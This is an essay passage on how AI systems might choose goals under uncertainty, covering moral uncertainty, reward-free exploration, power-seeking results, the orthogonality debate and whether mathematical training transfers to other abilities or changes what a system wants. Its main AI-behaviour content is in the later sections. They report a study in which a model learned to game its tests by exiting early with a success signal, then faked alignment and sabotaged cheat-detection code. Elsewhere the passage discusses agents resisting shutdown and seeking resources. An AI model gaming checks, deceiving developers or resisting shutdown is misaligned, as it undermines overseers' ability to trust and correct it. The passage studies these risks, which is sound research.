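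Bensinger's essay discussed a cruder version of indirect normativity, in which programmers tell an AI in ordinary English to do what they really mean and expect it to work out the details as it becomes more intelligent. He objected that programmers have to write the original code without a superintelligence's help. If their description of what the AI should move towards is slightly wrong, the more intelligent AI may fully understand the mistake but have no reason to correct it. Christiano's definition doesn't rely on ordinary English, but a mistake in it could have the same effect.

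The ideal process may not have a single natural result either. A commenter on *25 min talk on metaethical AI with questions from Stuart* liked Christiano's design because it assumes less about the nature of ethics than the one in the talk. The commenter also objected to the talk's design on the grounds that people's moral views seem to depend heavily on their surroundings and status games, as well as on their basic norms. This looks like a problem for Christiano's design too. If a simulated person would write one utility function after a thousand years in a monastery and another after a thousand years in a parliament, an exact definition would still select one, but which one would depend on the setting its author chose.

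### Choosing a problem before knowing the goal

An agent that is uncertain which precise goal it has can weigh the possibilities by their probabilities. Suppose the charity's system knows that its founders care about only one of three things, each equally likely: secure messages for aid workers, cheap deliveries of medicine, or flood forecasts. It has time for one project. It can develop a general method for solving equations, study a problem about primes that might help with secure messages, or study a problem about networks that would help mainly with deliveries. The projects have these values:

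| Project | Secure messages | Deliveries | Flood forecasts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General method | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Prime problem | 9 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Network problem | 0 | 9 | 1 | 3.33 |

The general method has the highest average, although it is the best project only if the founders care about floods.

A hint about the founders' goal could change the best choice. Let p be the probability that they care about secure messages, and suppose the other two goals remain equally likely. The prime problem is then worth 9p on average, the network problem is worth 5(1 − p), and the general method is still worth 4. The prime problem is the best choice if p is above 4/9, or about 44%, and the network problem is the best if p is below 20%. The general method is the best only between these figures. If it were worth 3 under each goal instead of 4, the network problem would be a better choice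 even without a hint.

This calculation treats a 9 for secure messages as equal to a 9 for deliveries, but a utility function has no natural unit. If we triple every number in the column for secure messages, the founders' preferences in that case stay the same, because 27 is to 12 as 9 is to 4. But the averages become 6.67 for the general method and 9 for the prime problem, so the prime problem now ranks higher. The three goals, taken separately, don't determine which version of the column the system should use.

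One could avoid this by giving the best project under each goal a score of 1 and the worst a score of 0, and scaling the rest in between. Tripling a column then doesn't change the scores. The general method averages 0.63, the network problem 0.42 and the prime problem 0.33.

However, these scores depend on which projects are on the list. Suppose the system thinks of a fourth project, which is worth 100 for flood forecasts and nothing otherwise. On the new scale, the general method's 4 for floods is close to zero, so its average falls to 0.31. The network problem now has the highest average, 0.34, even though the system has learned nothing new about either. People who study how to act under moral uncertainty face the same difficulty and haven't agreed on a rule for solving it.

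The system might do better to ask the founders what they want before starting. With the original numbers, an honest answer would let it choose a project worth 9, 9 or 4, for an average of 7.33. That is 3.33 more than it would get without asking, so asking is worthwhile if it uses up less than 3.33. This is Good's theorem, adjusted for the value used up by asking.

A partial answer can be nearly as useful. Suppose the system can learn only whether the founders care about secure messages. If they do, it earns 9 from the prime problem. If they don't, the network problem is worth 5 on average, so the overall average is

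(1/3) × 9 + (2/3) × 5 = 6.33.

One yes-or-no question therefore gives it 70% of the benefit of knowing the goal exactly.

### When there is nothing to find out

Suppose instead that the founders want all three things but have never decided how much of one they would give up for another. The columns now describe parts of a single preference, so there are no probabilities to average over and nothing to ask about. Dominance doesn't help, because none of the three original projects is at least as good as another in every column. Requiring a project to have the highest score under some set of weights doesn't rule any of them out either, since each one does.

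The system may then reasonably choose any of them, but it should be careful about changing its mind. Suppose it gives up the general method for the prime problem, and later gives that up for a weaker general method worth 3 in each column. Neither exchange is clearly a mistake, because the goal doesn't rank the two projects in either exchange. But the system ends up with something worse in every column than what it started with, even though it doesn't have circular preferences like Omohundro's traveller.

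A simple precaution is to remember the options one has given up and never to accept anything that is worse in every respect than one of them. A system that rewrites itself could do the same with its earlier versions. It could then move between versions that its goal doesn't rank without gradually getting worse at everything.

A system trained on human writing may fall back on habit when nobody gives it a goal. Ou (2026), in *Agents (or Humans) in Goal-Directed and Goalless Environments*, gave AI coding agents a clean computer and told them only to decide for themselves what to do. In each of 42 rounds, an agent set itself a goal based on what the previous round had left behind, then worked on it. After every fresh start, Anthropic's Claude built Conway's Game of Life, a simulation in which patterns of squares grow and die by simple rules, and OpenAI's Codex built a to-do list, although the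 programming language sometimes changed. Ou had expected the choice of project to be random.

After 42 rounds, neither program would have been easy to maintain. Claude had put tens of thousands of lines of code into a single file, and Codex had introduced a complicated structure too early. In an earlier trial, Ou had run a team of four agents for a week, one of which was responsible for proposing goals. That agent's proposals shrank to tasks like renaming a variable or adjusting the format of a log, and it never suggested rethinking the original design.

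Ou then told Claude to spend about 80% of its effort on improving existing work and 20% on exploring. Without this guideline, Claude kept adding shallow features to its simulation, but with it, Claude moved on to more advanced mathematics, including versions of the simulation in continuous space. The guideline is more a standard for how to work than a goal, because it doesn't specify what to build.

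This informal account on a personal blog doesn't give the number of restarts or a measure of how advanced the work was. It is still a good reason not to treat an agent without instructions as neutral. If each agent really chose its project so consistently, training had already given it a strong tendency, whether or not one calls that a goal.

### Preparing for a goal that arrives later

An agent that expects to learn its goal later can meanwhile learn how its surroundings work. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2020) studied how much extra data this takes. In the exploration phase, an agent acts for a number of episodes of H steps each and records the states it visits and the actions it takes, but receives no rewards. In the planning phase, it receives a reward function, which an opponent may have designed to be as difficult as possible.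 The agent must then use its records to find a way of behaving whose expected reward is within a small amount ε of the best possible.

With S states and A actions, Jin and colleagues' method needs a number of episodes roughly proportional to

S²A / ε²,

multiplied by a factor that depends on H. They also proved that no method could do much better in general. For an agent that knows the reward function from the start, the corresponding figure is SA/ε². Not knowing the goal therefore multiplies the data required by about S, so an environment with 1,000 states could take roughly 1,000 times as much exploration.

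A button that sends you to one of 100 rooms at random shows where the extra factor comes from. If somebody tells you in advance which 37 rooms contain prizes, pressing the button 100 times will usually let you estimate your chance of a prize to within about 5 percentage points. But if an opponent places the prizes after your 100 presses, they can put them all in rooms you never reached, since there will probably be about 37 of those. You would then conclude from your records that the button never leads to a prize, when the true chance is about 37%. To be safe against any placement, you need a good estimate for every group of rooms.

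*Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (2020) presents a more direct method, based on an algorithm from 1994. It reduces the agent's error for every way of behaving and every reward function at once, and it needs less data than Jin and colleagues' method.

Even so, a factor of S would be impractical in a very large environment. *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) avoids this factor when a list of d features describes each state and action, and the rewards and the chances of moving between states depend linearly on those features. During exploration, its algorithm gives the agent an artificial reward for going where it is most uncertain. The number of episodes it needs is roughly proportional to d³H⁶/ε², however many states there are.

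*Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* (2022) then showed that, in environments of this kind, an agent needs little extra data if it doesn't know the reward in advance. The data needed grows with d² in both cases. Similarly, in a city with numbered streets on a regular grid, a delivery driver who understands the numbering is hardly held back by not yet knowing the addresses.

All these results assume that every episode starts afresh, so exploration does no lasting harm. Outside a simulation, an agent that doesn't know its goal might use up or destroy something that later turns out to matter. Exploring mathematics is safer, since a failed proof only wastes time. But mathematics has no finite list of states to explore, so the guarantees don't apply to it directly.

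An agent could prepare a set of skills instead of a map. In skill discovery, a system learns several ways of behaving without reward, usually by making them as easy as possible to tell apart. A robot in a square room might learn to go to each of the four corners, because where it stopped would show which skill it was using.

*The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021) proves that methods of this kind don't learn a best skill for every possible reward function. Each finds at most as many distinct skills as there are states. With ten states and two actions in each, that is at most ten skills, compared with 2¹⁰ = 1,024 fixed rules for choosing actions. Many of those rules may lead to the same behaviour, but there can still be rewards for which none of the ten skills is best.

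They also show that, under a particular assumption about how an agent adapts once it learns its reward, the average of these skills is the best starting point if the reward turns out to be the worst possible one. An agent with a vague goal can therefore prepare quite well for whatever specific goal it ends up with, but it will usually still have something to learn once it knows that goal.

### Whether general means always win

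General preparation may be so useful that every agent with a long-term goal should begin with it. LessWrong members discussed this idea under names such as "goal system zero" and "universal instrumental values". In one summary, agents that are serious about their long-term goals would first take control of large amounts of space and resources, partly so that aliens don't consume them. The writer allowed that an agent could avoid this behaviour if it cared less about the distant future or worked under constraints, but it would then be less likely to achieve its long-term goal.

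Another member thought that an agent in a close community might even adopt power as a final goal, because the agent works more and more towards other people's goals and power helps with nearly any of them. But when somebody had proposed making such means an AI's final goals, others had called the result unfriendly. They had good reason to worry, because an agent that collects resources for a later purpose will spend them once it learns what that purpose is, whereas one that wants them for their own sake may refuse.

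In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) tried to state the case for general means mathematically. Their model divides the universe into regions, and an agent acts in each one. Some actions use resources and others produce them. The agent's utility is the sum of the values it places on the regions' final states. Resources can include techniques as well as energy or matter, so a new method of proof could count as a resource.

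Benson-Tilsen and Soares call an agent indifferent to a region if the region's final state doesn't affect the agent's utility. They define a "cheap lunch" as a series of actions in one region that produces something new and eventually replaces any resources it uses. For example, making solar panels takes energy, but the panels later generate enough to replace it. Suppose the agent planned to do nothing productive in a region to which it is indifferent. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that adding a cheap lunch there can't lower the agent's utility, provided the cheap lunch uses only resources that the rest of the plan leaves free. It raises the agent's utility if the new resources make a better plan possible elsewhere.

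Marvin Minsky speculated that an AI trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about primes, might consume the Earth to build more powerful computers. "Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals" presents a model in which this would follow if the AI cared only about the proof and more computers would help, even if it didn't dislike people. The paper also predicts that such an agent would trade with others only as long as trading gained it more than taking what it wanted.

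The proof shows why general means appeal to so many agents, but an agent with an empty utility function gains nothing from them. The model also values a plan only by its final outcome, so delay itself doesn't count against the plan.

In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Alexander Turner and colleagues asked what share of possible goals would favour a given action. Suppose one door leads to a single room and another leads to a hall with three rooms, and you must eventually settle in one of the four. If each room is equally likely to be your favourite, there is a 75% chance that you will prefer the door to the hall. For an AI, allowing people to switch it off can be like choosing the single room. Turner and colleagues proved that, in environments with suitable symmetries, most goals favour actions that keep more options available.

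The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow reached a more sceptical conclusion in *Instrumental Divergence*. He considered an ideally rational agent with desires chosen at random, and found that it would be somewhat biased towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve its desires, or give it more options later. He did not find a similar bias towards the other means on Bostrom's list, which include self-improvement and acquiring resources.

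Part of the disagreement seems to be about indifference. Suppose an agent could cut down a forest to get timber worth 1 unit to its other projects. If it is indifferent to the forest, it will always do so. But an agent with random desires will usually care about the forest one way or the other. If the value it places on cutting the forest down is equally likely to be anything from −5 to +5, it will do so whenever that value is above −1, which is 60% of the time. If the timber is worth only 0.1, the figure is 51%. General means still have an advantage, but it can be very small.

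These results may be more useful as guidance for an agent that doesn't know its own goal than as predictions about AI systems, because nobody draws a trained system's goals at random. An agent with no idea which room it will prefer has good reason to choose the hall, and that reason weakens as it learns more about its goal.

It also gets weaker as time runs out, as the case for a rewrite does for the Gödel machine. Suppose the charity's system has ten years to work, and each year spent on general methods raises what it can achieve in each later year by 20% of its starting level. If it prepares for k years, its total achievement is

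(10 − k) × (1 + 0.2k).

This is 10 with no preparation, 11.2 with two or three years of it, and 10 again with five. A system that spends all ten years on general methods achieves nothing for the founders.

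## Whether mathematical skill is neutral between goals

If the charity's system spends its first two years getting better at mathematics, it doesn't seem to take sides between malaria and floods. Someone who calls mathematical skill neutral in this way could mean that

- an agent can have the skill whatever its final goal is,
- the skill helps every goal equally, or
- an agent that acquires the skill keeps the goals it had before.

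A skill can be compatible with different goals, be equally useful for them, or have no effect on the learner's goals, and none of these properties implies the others. Locksmiths and burglars can both pick locks, so that skill is compatible with quite different goals. But it helps a burglar far more than a baker, and a bored teenager who learns it for fun may become interested in burglary.

### Whether a good mathematician could want anything

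Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that intelligence in general, at any level, can go with any goals. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept the thesis on one reading but object to how people use it. They reconstruct the usual argument that AI could destroy humanity from two premises: superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the orthogonality thesis is true. They think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each.

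An AI that escaped human control would need general intelligence like ours, but greater. People can ask whether their goals are any good, so a generally intelligent AI presumably could too. The orthogonality thesis is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding means to a given end. If Müller and Cannon are right, an argument that relies on both the orthogonality thesis and the claim that AI could escape human control is invalid, because it uses "intelligence" in two different senses.

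Their main example is an imaginary, hugely improved Go program. An ordinary Go program considers only the board. To be dangerous in the way Omohundro described, the improved one would have to consider the world outside the game and notice that it can't win if someone switches it off. Müller and Cannon ask why a program that could do this would never notice that killing everyone would be bad. They find it arbitrary to suppose that it could have one thought but not the other.

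Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the program could consider both thoughts, but that considering a claim is different from accepting it. More intelligent people are less likely to believe that the Moon is made of green cheese, because that claim is false. For an agent that cares only about winning at Go, "bad" means "leads to fewer wins". If killing everyone would not change the number of wins, the claim that it would be bad is false by that agent's standard, and greater intelligence would make the agent less likely to accept it.

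He also sees no need for two kinds of intelligence, because reasoning about goals can itself serve a goal. Suppose an AI that makes paper clips considers whether it should preserve ecosystems instead. Its only criterion for choosing between the two goals is the number of paper clips. Switching would usually lead to fewer of them, so it keeps its goal.

The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an AI couldn't come to see that ecosystems were worth more than paper clips. Häggström answered that an AI that did so would never have had paper clips as its final goal. Its goal would have been to make paper clips until it found something worthier. He later conceded that this answer is a little circular, because it assumes that agents can have stable final goals, which is part of what is in dispute.

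Häggström's reply would fail if objective moral truths existed, any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and discovering them would move the agent to act on them. Philosophers disagree about all three conditions. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) contrasts Bostrom with Derek Parfit and Peter Singer, who hoped that the ability to reason about means might lead to moral insight. Bostrom is closer to David Hume, who thought that such reasoning was compatible with any final end.

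Müller and Cannon suspect that people who warn about AI tacitly assume that no goal is better than any other, which would make it impossible to discuss whether human extinction would be bad. Häggström calls this a straw man, since he is very sceptical about objective moral truths but still argues about ethics almost daily.

This dispute matters less for mathematics than for intelligence in general. A proof checker will accept a correct proof whatever its author's goals, and a prover can be extremely good at its task without questioning the task itself. Choosing problems is more like the reflection that Müller and Cannon have in mind, since a mathematician who never asked whether a line of work was worth continuing would waste a lot of time. But a mathematician can ask which problems are worthwhile for mathematics without asking whether mathematics is worthwhile. Parfit compared moral truths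 with mathematical ones, and if he was right, skill at finding one kind might help with finding the other, though few people judge someone's character by their mathematical ability.

Even if a skill is compatible with any goal, some environments may prevent people with certain goals from acquiring it. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) distinguishes strong and weak versions of the orthogonality thesis. The strong version holds that more or less any combination of intelligence and final goal is possible in any environment, while the weak version holds only that each combination is possible in some environment. Suppose a country teaches mathematics only to people who want to be soldiers, and can reliably tell who is pretending. A pacifist could become a good mathematician abroad but not at home. This would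 refute the strong version for mathematics but not the weak one.

Neither version implies that every combination is likely. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes arguments about AI that move from the modest claim that an intelligent system could have almost any goal to a conclusion about how likely a hostile system is. Systems that learn mathematics from human writing also learn a lot about people, so their goals, if they have any, probably aren't a random selection from all possible goals. The compatibility claim seems right for skill at proving, if it means only that a very good prover could have almost any goal in some environment or other.

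### Goods that are useful whatever one wants

The philosopher John Rawls needed a list of things that would be useful to people who didn't know their own goals. In his thought experiment, the original position, people choose principles of justice for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance" that hides their class, talents, religion and values. Critics objected that nobody could choose rationally without knowing their main purposes in life.

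The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* explains Rawls's answer. People behind the veil know they will need certain "primary social goods" to pursue their purposes, "whatever they may be". These goods are rights and liberties, powers and opportunities, income and wealth, and the social conditions for self-respect. Someone who doesn't know whether she will be a nun or a racing driver can still be fairly sure she will want freedom of religion and of movement, or at least that she won't want to be without both.

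Thomas Nagel and Adina Schwartz doubted that the list was neutral. As Adrian Piper explains in *Rawls's Instrumentalism*, Schwartz objected to the assumption that everyone behind the veil would prefer more of these goods to less. She thought it would lead to a society based on a preference for more wealth, which someone who discovered she was a socialist would find unacceptable. Nagel argued that the very idea of primary goods favours individualistic ways of life over those that depend on relationships between people. When the veil lifted, some people might find they had agreed to arrangements that violated their deepest convictions.

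Rawls pointed out that nobody has to accept more of these goods than they want. Similarly, the gardener can always ignore her good frost forecast. But Schwartz's socialist objects to living in a society organized around getting money, and she can't change that by giving her own away.

The same objection applies to mathematical skill. An adult who knows algebra can usually leave it unused without harm, but teaching it can take the place of teaching something else. Suppose a village can afford only one extra teacher, and hires one for mathematics instead of music because mathematics will be useful whatever the children decide to do. No child is worse off for knowing more algebra, but the village has no choir. The choice helps a future engineer more than a future singer, and someone whose idea of a good life is singing with her neighbours might have preferred to know less mathematics.

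It is harder to define what it means for a skill to help two goals equally. Utility functions have no natural unit, so one can't just add up how much each person gains. But one can compare gains in something both people use, such as time. If better mathematics saves a delivery company 1,000 hours of driving a week and a hospice one hour of arranging rotas, the company gains far more time. Hardly any theorem would help someone whose goal is to sit with his dying mother.

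### The advantage of goals that are easy to measure

In *What failure looks like*, Paul Christiano (2019) worries that machine learning will serve some goals much better than others. If he wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, he can try many approaches and see which ones work. If he wants to help Bob work out whether a vote for Alice would lead to the kind of society Bob wants, trial and error is much less useful, because he can't quickly tell whether it has worked. Christiano draws similar contrasts between increasing someone's reported satisfaction and helping them live a good life, and between reducing reported crime and preventing crime.

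For example, suppose a city has 10,000 crimes a year and victims report 60% of them, or 6,000. The police could prevent 1,000 crimes, which would leave 5,400 reports. Or they could make the reporting form so long that only half of victims fill it in, which would leave 5,000. A system that tried to minimize reports would choose the longer form. The more policies it could search through, the more likely it would be to find one that reduces reports without reducing crime.

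Christiano expects people to fix such problems for a while by improving their measures. He thinks that as the systems become more complicated, fixing the problems will become too hard for human reasoning, and people will leave this to trial and error as well. Eventually, easily measured goals would determine society's direction, even though people might be getting richer and there might never be a moment when everyone agreed that something had gone wrong.

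Carl Shulman, who also writes about the risks of AI, doubted in the comments that this stage would last. He thought that people with fairly trustworthy AI would immediately use it to make more trustworthy AI and to reverse much of the damage. If they had already lost the power to do so, he thought, they would soon lose nearly all control over the future. Christiano agreed that the stage could be brief.

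Mathematical skill probably has some of the same bias. To apply mathematics to a goal, people first have to express the goal, or a proxy for it, in exact terms. This is easy if the goal is to reduce the total distance that a fleet of vans drives, but much harder if it is to reduce loneliness. A programme designed to improve scores on a loneliness questionnaire may change people's answers without making them less lonely.

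But mathematics can also make goals easier to measure. If the city surveyed 400 randomly chosen victims each year, a statistician would usually notice that the share who reported the crime had fallen from 60% to 50%, and the longer form would no longer look like a success. Whether people use mathematics more often to expose bad measures or to exploit them depends on who pays for the work and what they want to know.

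The bias can do harm even when mathematics helps everybody. Suppose a foundation divides £100,000 between a delivery charity and one that visits lonely people, in proportion to what each can show for every pound it spends. At first they do equally well and get £50,000 each. Better mathematics then makes the delivery charity three times as effective per pound and the visiting charity 20% more effective. The foundation now gives them about £71,400 and £28,600. The visiting charity achieves

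1.2 × 28,600 / 50,000 ≈ 69%

of what it did before, although mathematics has made it better at its work.

So mathematical skill doesn't help every goal equally, but it plausibly does some good for most goals that are at all complex, as long as the agent has time to use it and isn't competing with others who gain more from it.

### Whether skill in mathematics carries over to other tasks

How widely mathematical skill helps also depends on whether improving it improves other abilities. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 language models trained to reason and found that many that did well in mathematics had not improved elsewhere. The training method best predicted whether gains carried over to other tasks. They generally did in models trained by reinforcement learning, while models trained by supervised fine-tuning,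 in which they imitate worked solutions, often became worse at tasks that needed little reasoning.

The models in this comparison differed in many other ways, so Huan and colleagues also ran a controlled test. They started with one model, Qwen3-14B-Base, and about 47,000 mathematics problems. One copy learned to imitate correct solutions written by a larger Qwen model. Another attempted the same problems and received rewards for correct final answers, using the GRPO method. Each score below is an average over four tests:

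| Training | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Little reasoning needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7% | 30.2% | 45.7% |
| Imitating solutions | 49.8% | 45.3% | 21.1% |
| Rewards for correct answers | 53.8% | 51.0% | 53.2% |

The 51.0% is the average of the four scores Huan and colleagues list, although they report it as 60.0% in their table. The tests of other reasoning covered science, coding, planning and medical knowledge. The last column includes tests of following instructions and answering questions in a conversation.

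Training the model to imitate solutions almost doubled its score in mathematics but more than halved its average on tasks that needed little reasoning. On a test of following instructions, its score fell from 69.2% to 42.3%, while the copy trained with rewards scored 70.0%. Both copies were trained only on the same mathematics problems, so the problems can't explain the difference.

Huan and colleagues looked for an explanation in the models' choice of words. They asked each copy to write a resignation email and counted the words, or parts of words, that the original model would have ranked differently at the same point. The copy trained with rewards had 14, while the copy trained to imitate solutions had 158, including "Wait", which it used repeatedly. The second copy seems to have learned the habits of someone working through a hard problem and used them even in an email that posed no such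 problem.

To measure transfer, they divided the average relative gain on other tasks by the average relative gain in mathematics and multiplied by 100. The copy trained with rewards scored 79.6 for other reasoning, which seems to mean that most of its progress carried over. But much of that score comes from one planning test, on which its result rose from 10.7% to 65.4%. The copy that imitated solutions and a second one that imitated shorter answers both rose to almost 70% on the same test. Since the rise was large under every method, it may have happened because the original model had trouble giving answers in the expected form, rather than because mathematics taught it to plan.

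Without the planning test, the index for the copy trained with rewards falls to about 15. That copy's average on the other three reasoning tests still rises from 36.6% to 46.2%, whereas the first imitating copy reaches only 37.5%. The index can also mislead in the other direction. The copy that learned from shorter answers scored 741.5, mainly because the index divided its gain on the planning test by its very small gain in mathematics.

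Rewarding correct mathematics therefore improved some other kinds of reasoning, but much less than it improved mathematics. The result also comes from only one model, from a family that has responded unusually well to reinforcement learning, even when the rewards were random.

Two other studies from the summer of 2025 found similarly uneven results. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from a Cross-Domain Perspective*, by Cheng and colleagues, compared six kinds of reasoning. Mathematics, coding and science improved fairly easily when a model was trained on something else, perhaps because models had already been trained on so much text about them. Logic puzzles, simulation and reasoning about tables improved much less unless the model was trained on those tasks. *Breaking Barriers*, by Hu and colleagues, found that gains from reinforcement learning carried over inconsistently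 and could disappear in fields that need a different style of reasoning.

All three studies used models much weaker than the best ones of 2026, so the amount of transfer may be different now. Their results are evidence against the idea that mathematical training helps equally with everything. They also partly support Hanson's suspicion that "intelligence" covers many abilities that have to improve separately, although some of the gains carried over.

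### Whether learning mathematics changes what a system wants

An agent that could choose its own training would have reason to avoid any lesson that changed its final goal. Häggström's AI keeps making paper clips for the same reason, which people who write about AI call goal integrity. Such an agent would study mathematics only if it expected the study to serve its present goal, and it would stop if it noticed that goal starting to change.

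Even this ideal agent might give up its goal in some cases. Häggström imagines a more powerful AI that cares about ecosystems and can read the paper clip maker's code. It threatens to destroy every paper clip it finds unless the paper clip maker adopts its goal. In return, it offers to build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paper clips, as big as the Swedish mountain Kebnekaise. The paper clip maker agrees because accepting would result in more paper clips. It could agree to study ecology or topology for a similar reason, and its goal could change as a result.

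People aren't much like this agent. Häggström thinks that they don't clearly know their final goals, which makes it easier for others to influence them. Somebody might learn probability to win at poker, find that she likes probability more, and stop playing poker. It would be odd to call this a mistake, but learning the skill changed her goals.

Language models don't choose their training either, and training that strengthens one habit can change others. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic reported an example in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). They gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming exercises, then trained it on real exercises where they knew such cheating was possible. One way to cheat is to make a program exit early with the signal for success, so that it appears to have passed its tests.

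The model learned to cheat, as the researchers had expected. But it also began to behave badly in situations unrelated to passing tests. It cooperated with malicious users and pretended to share its developers' aims. When asked to work on code for detecting this kind of cheating, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. Ordinary safety training then made it behave well in conversations, but not always when carrying out tasks.

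When the instructions described cheating as acceptable in these exercises, the model still learned to cheat, but the bad behaviour mostly didn't spread. The skill's effect on the model's other behaviour therefore depended on how the researchers presented it. Similarly, children who play a card game that rewards bluffing don't usually become liars, because everyone has agreed that bluffing is part of the game.

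There is some comparable evidence for mathematics. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues trained small language models on several kinds of flawed text. Models trained on school mathematics problems with wrong solutions became more likely to flatter people, make up facts and even express malicious wishes, although the problems were about things like quantities and prices. This may be because a model trained on wrong answers learns to write like a character who would give them, and such a character may be careless or ill-intentioned in other ways too.

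This experiment shows that practice at getting mathematics wrong can change how a model behaves elsewhere, which is weak evidence about what happens when a model gets better at mathematics. The controlled test by Huan and colleagues is closer to that question. On the instructions test, the model trained with rewards for correct answers chose its words almost exactly as it had before training. The change was about 15 times as large in the imitating copy that had learned from shorter answers. This is somewhat reassuring, but the test didn't measure motives, and a model could keep nearly all its habits of speech while changing its answers to a few very important questions.

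A closer parallel to Anthropic's finding would be a prover that learned to exploit a fault in its proof checker. The model that gave nearly the same answer to every problem, because its rewards depended only on agreement, also earned rewards without doing mathematics. One could test whether such a model also became more willing to deceive people or sabotage their work. The bad behaviour might spread less than in Anthropic's experiment, since that model was never told that its trick was cheating, but this is only a guess.

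An agent can therefore gain mathematical skill without its goals changing, but one can't assume this without knowing how it acquired the skill. Rewarding correct answers seems fairly safe if the answers are hard to fake. Imitating a teacher can pass on the teacher's other habits along with the mathematics. A reward that a system can earn by cheating may teach it that people want it to cheat, or that it is the sort of system that cheats.
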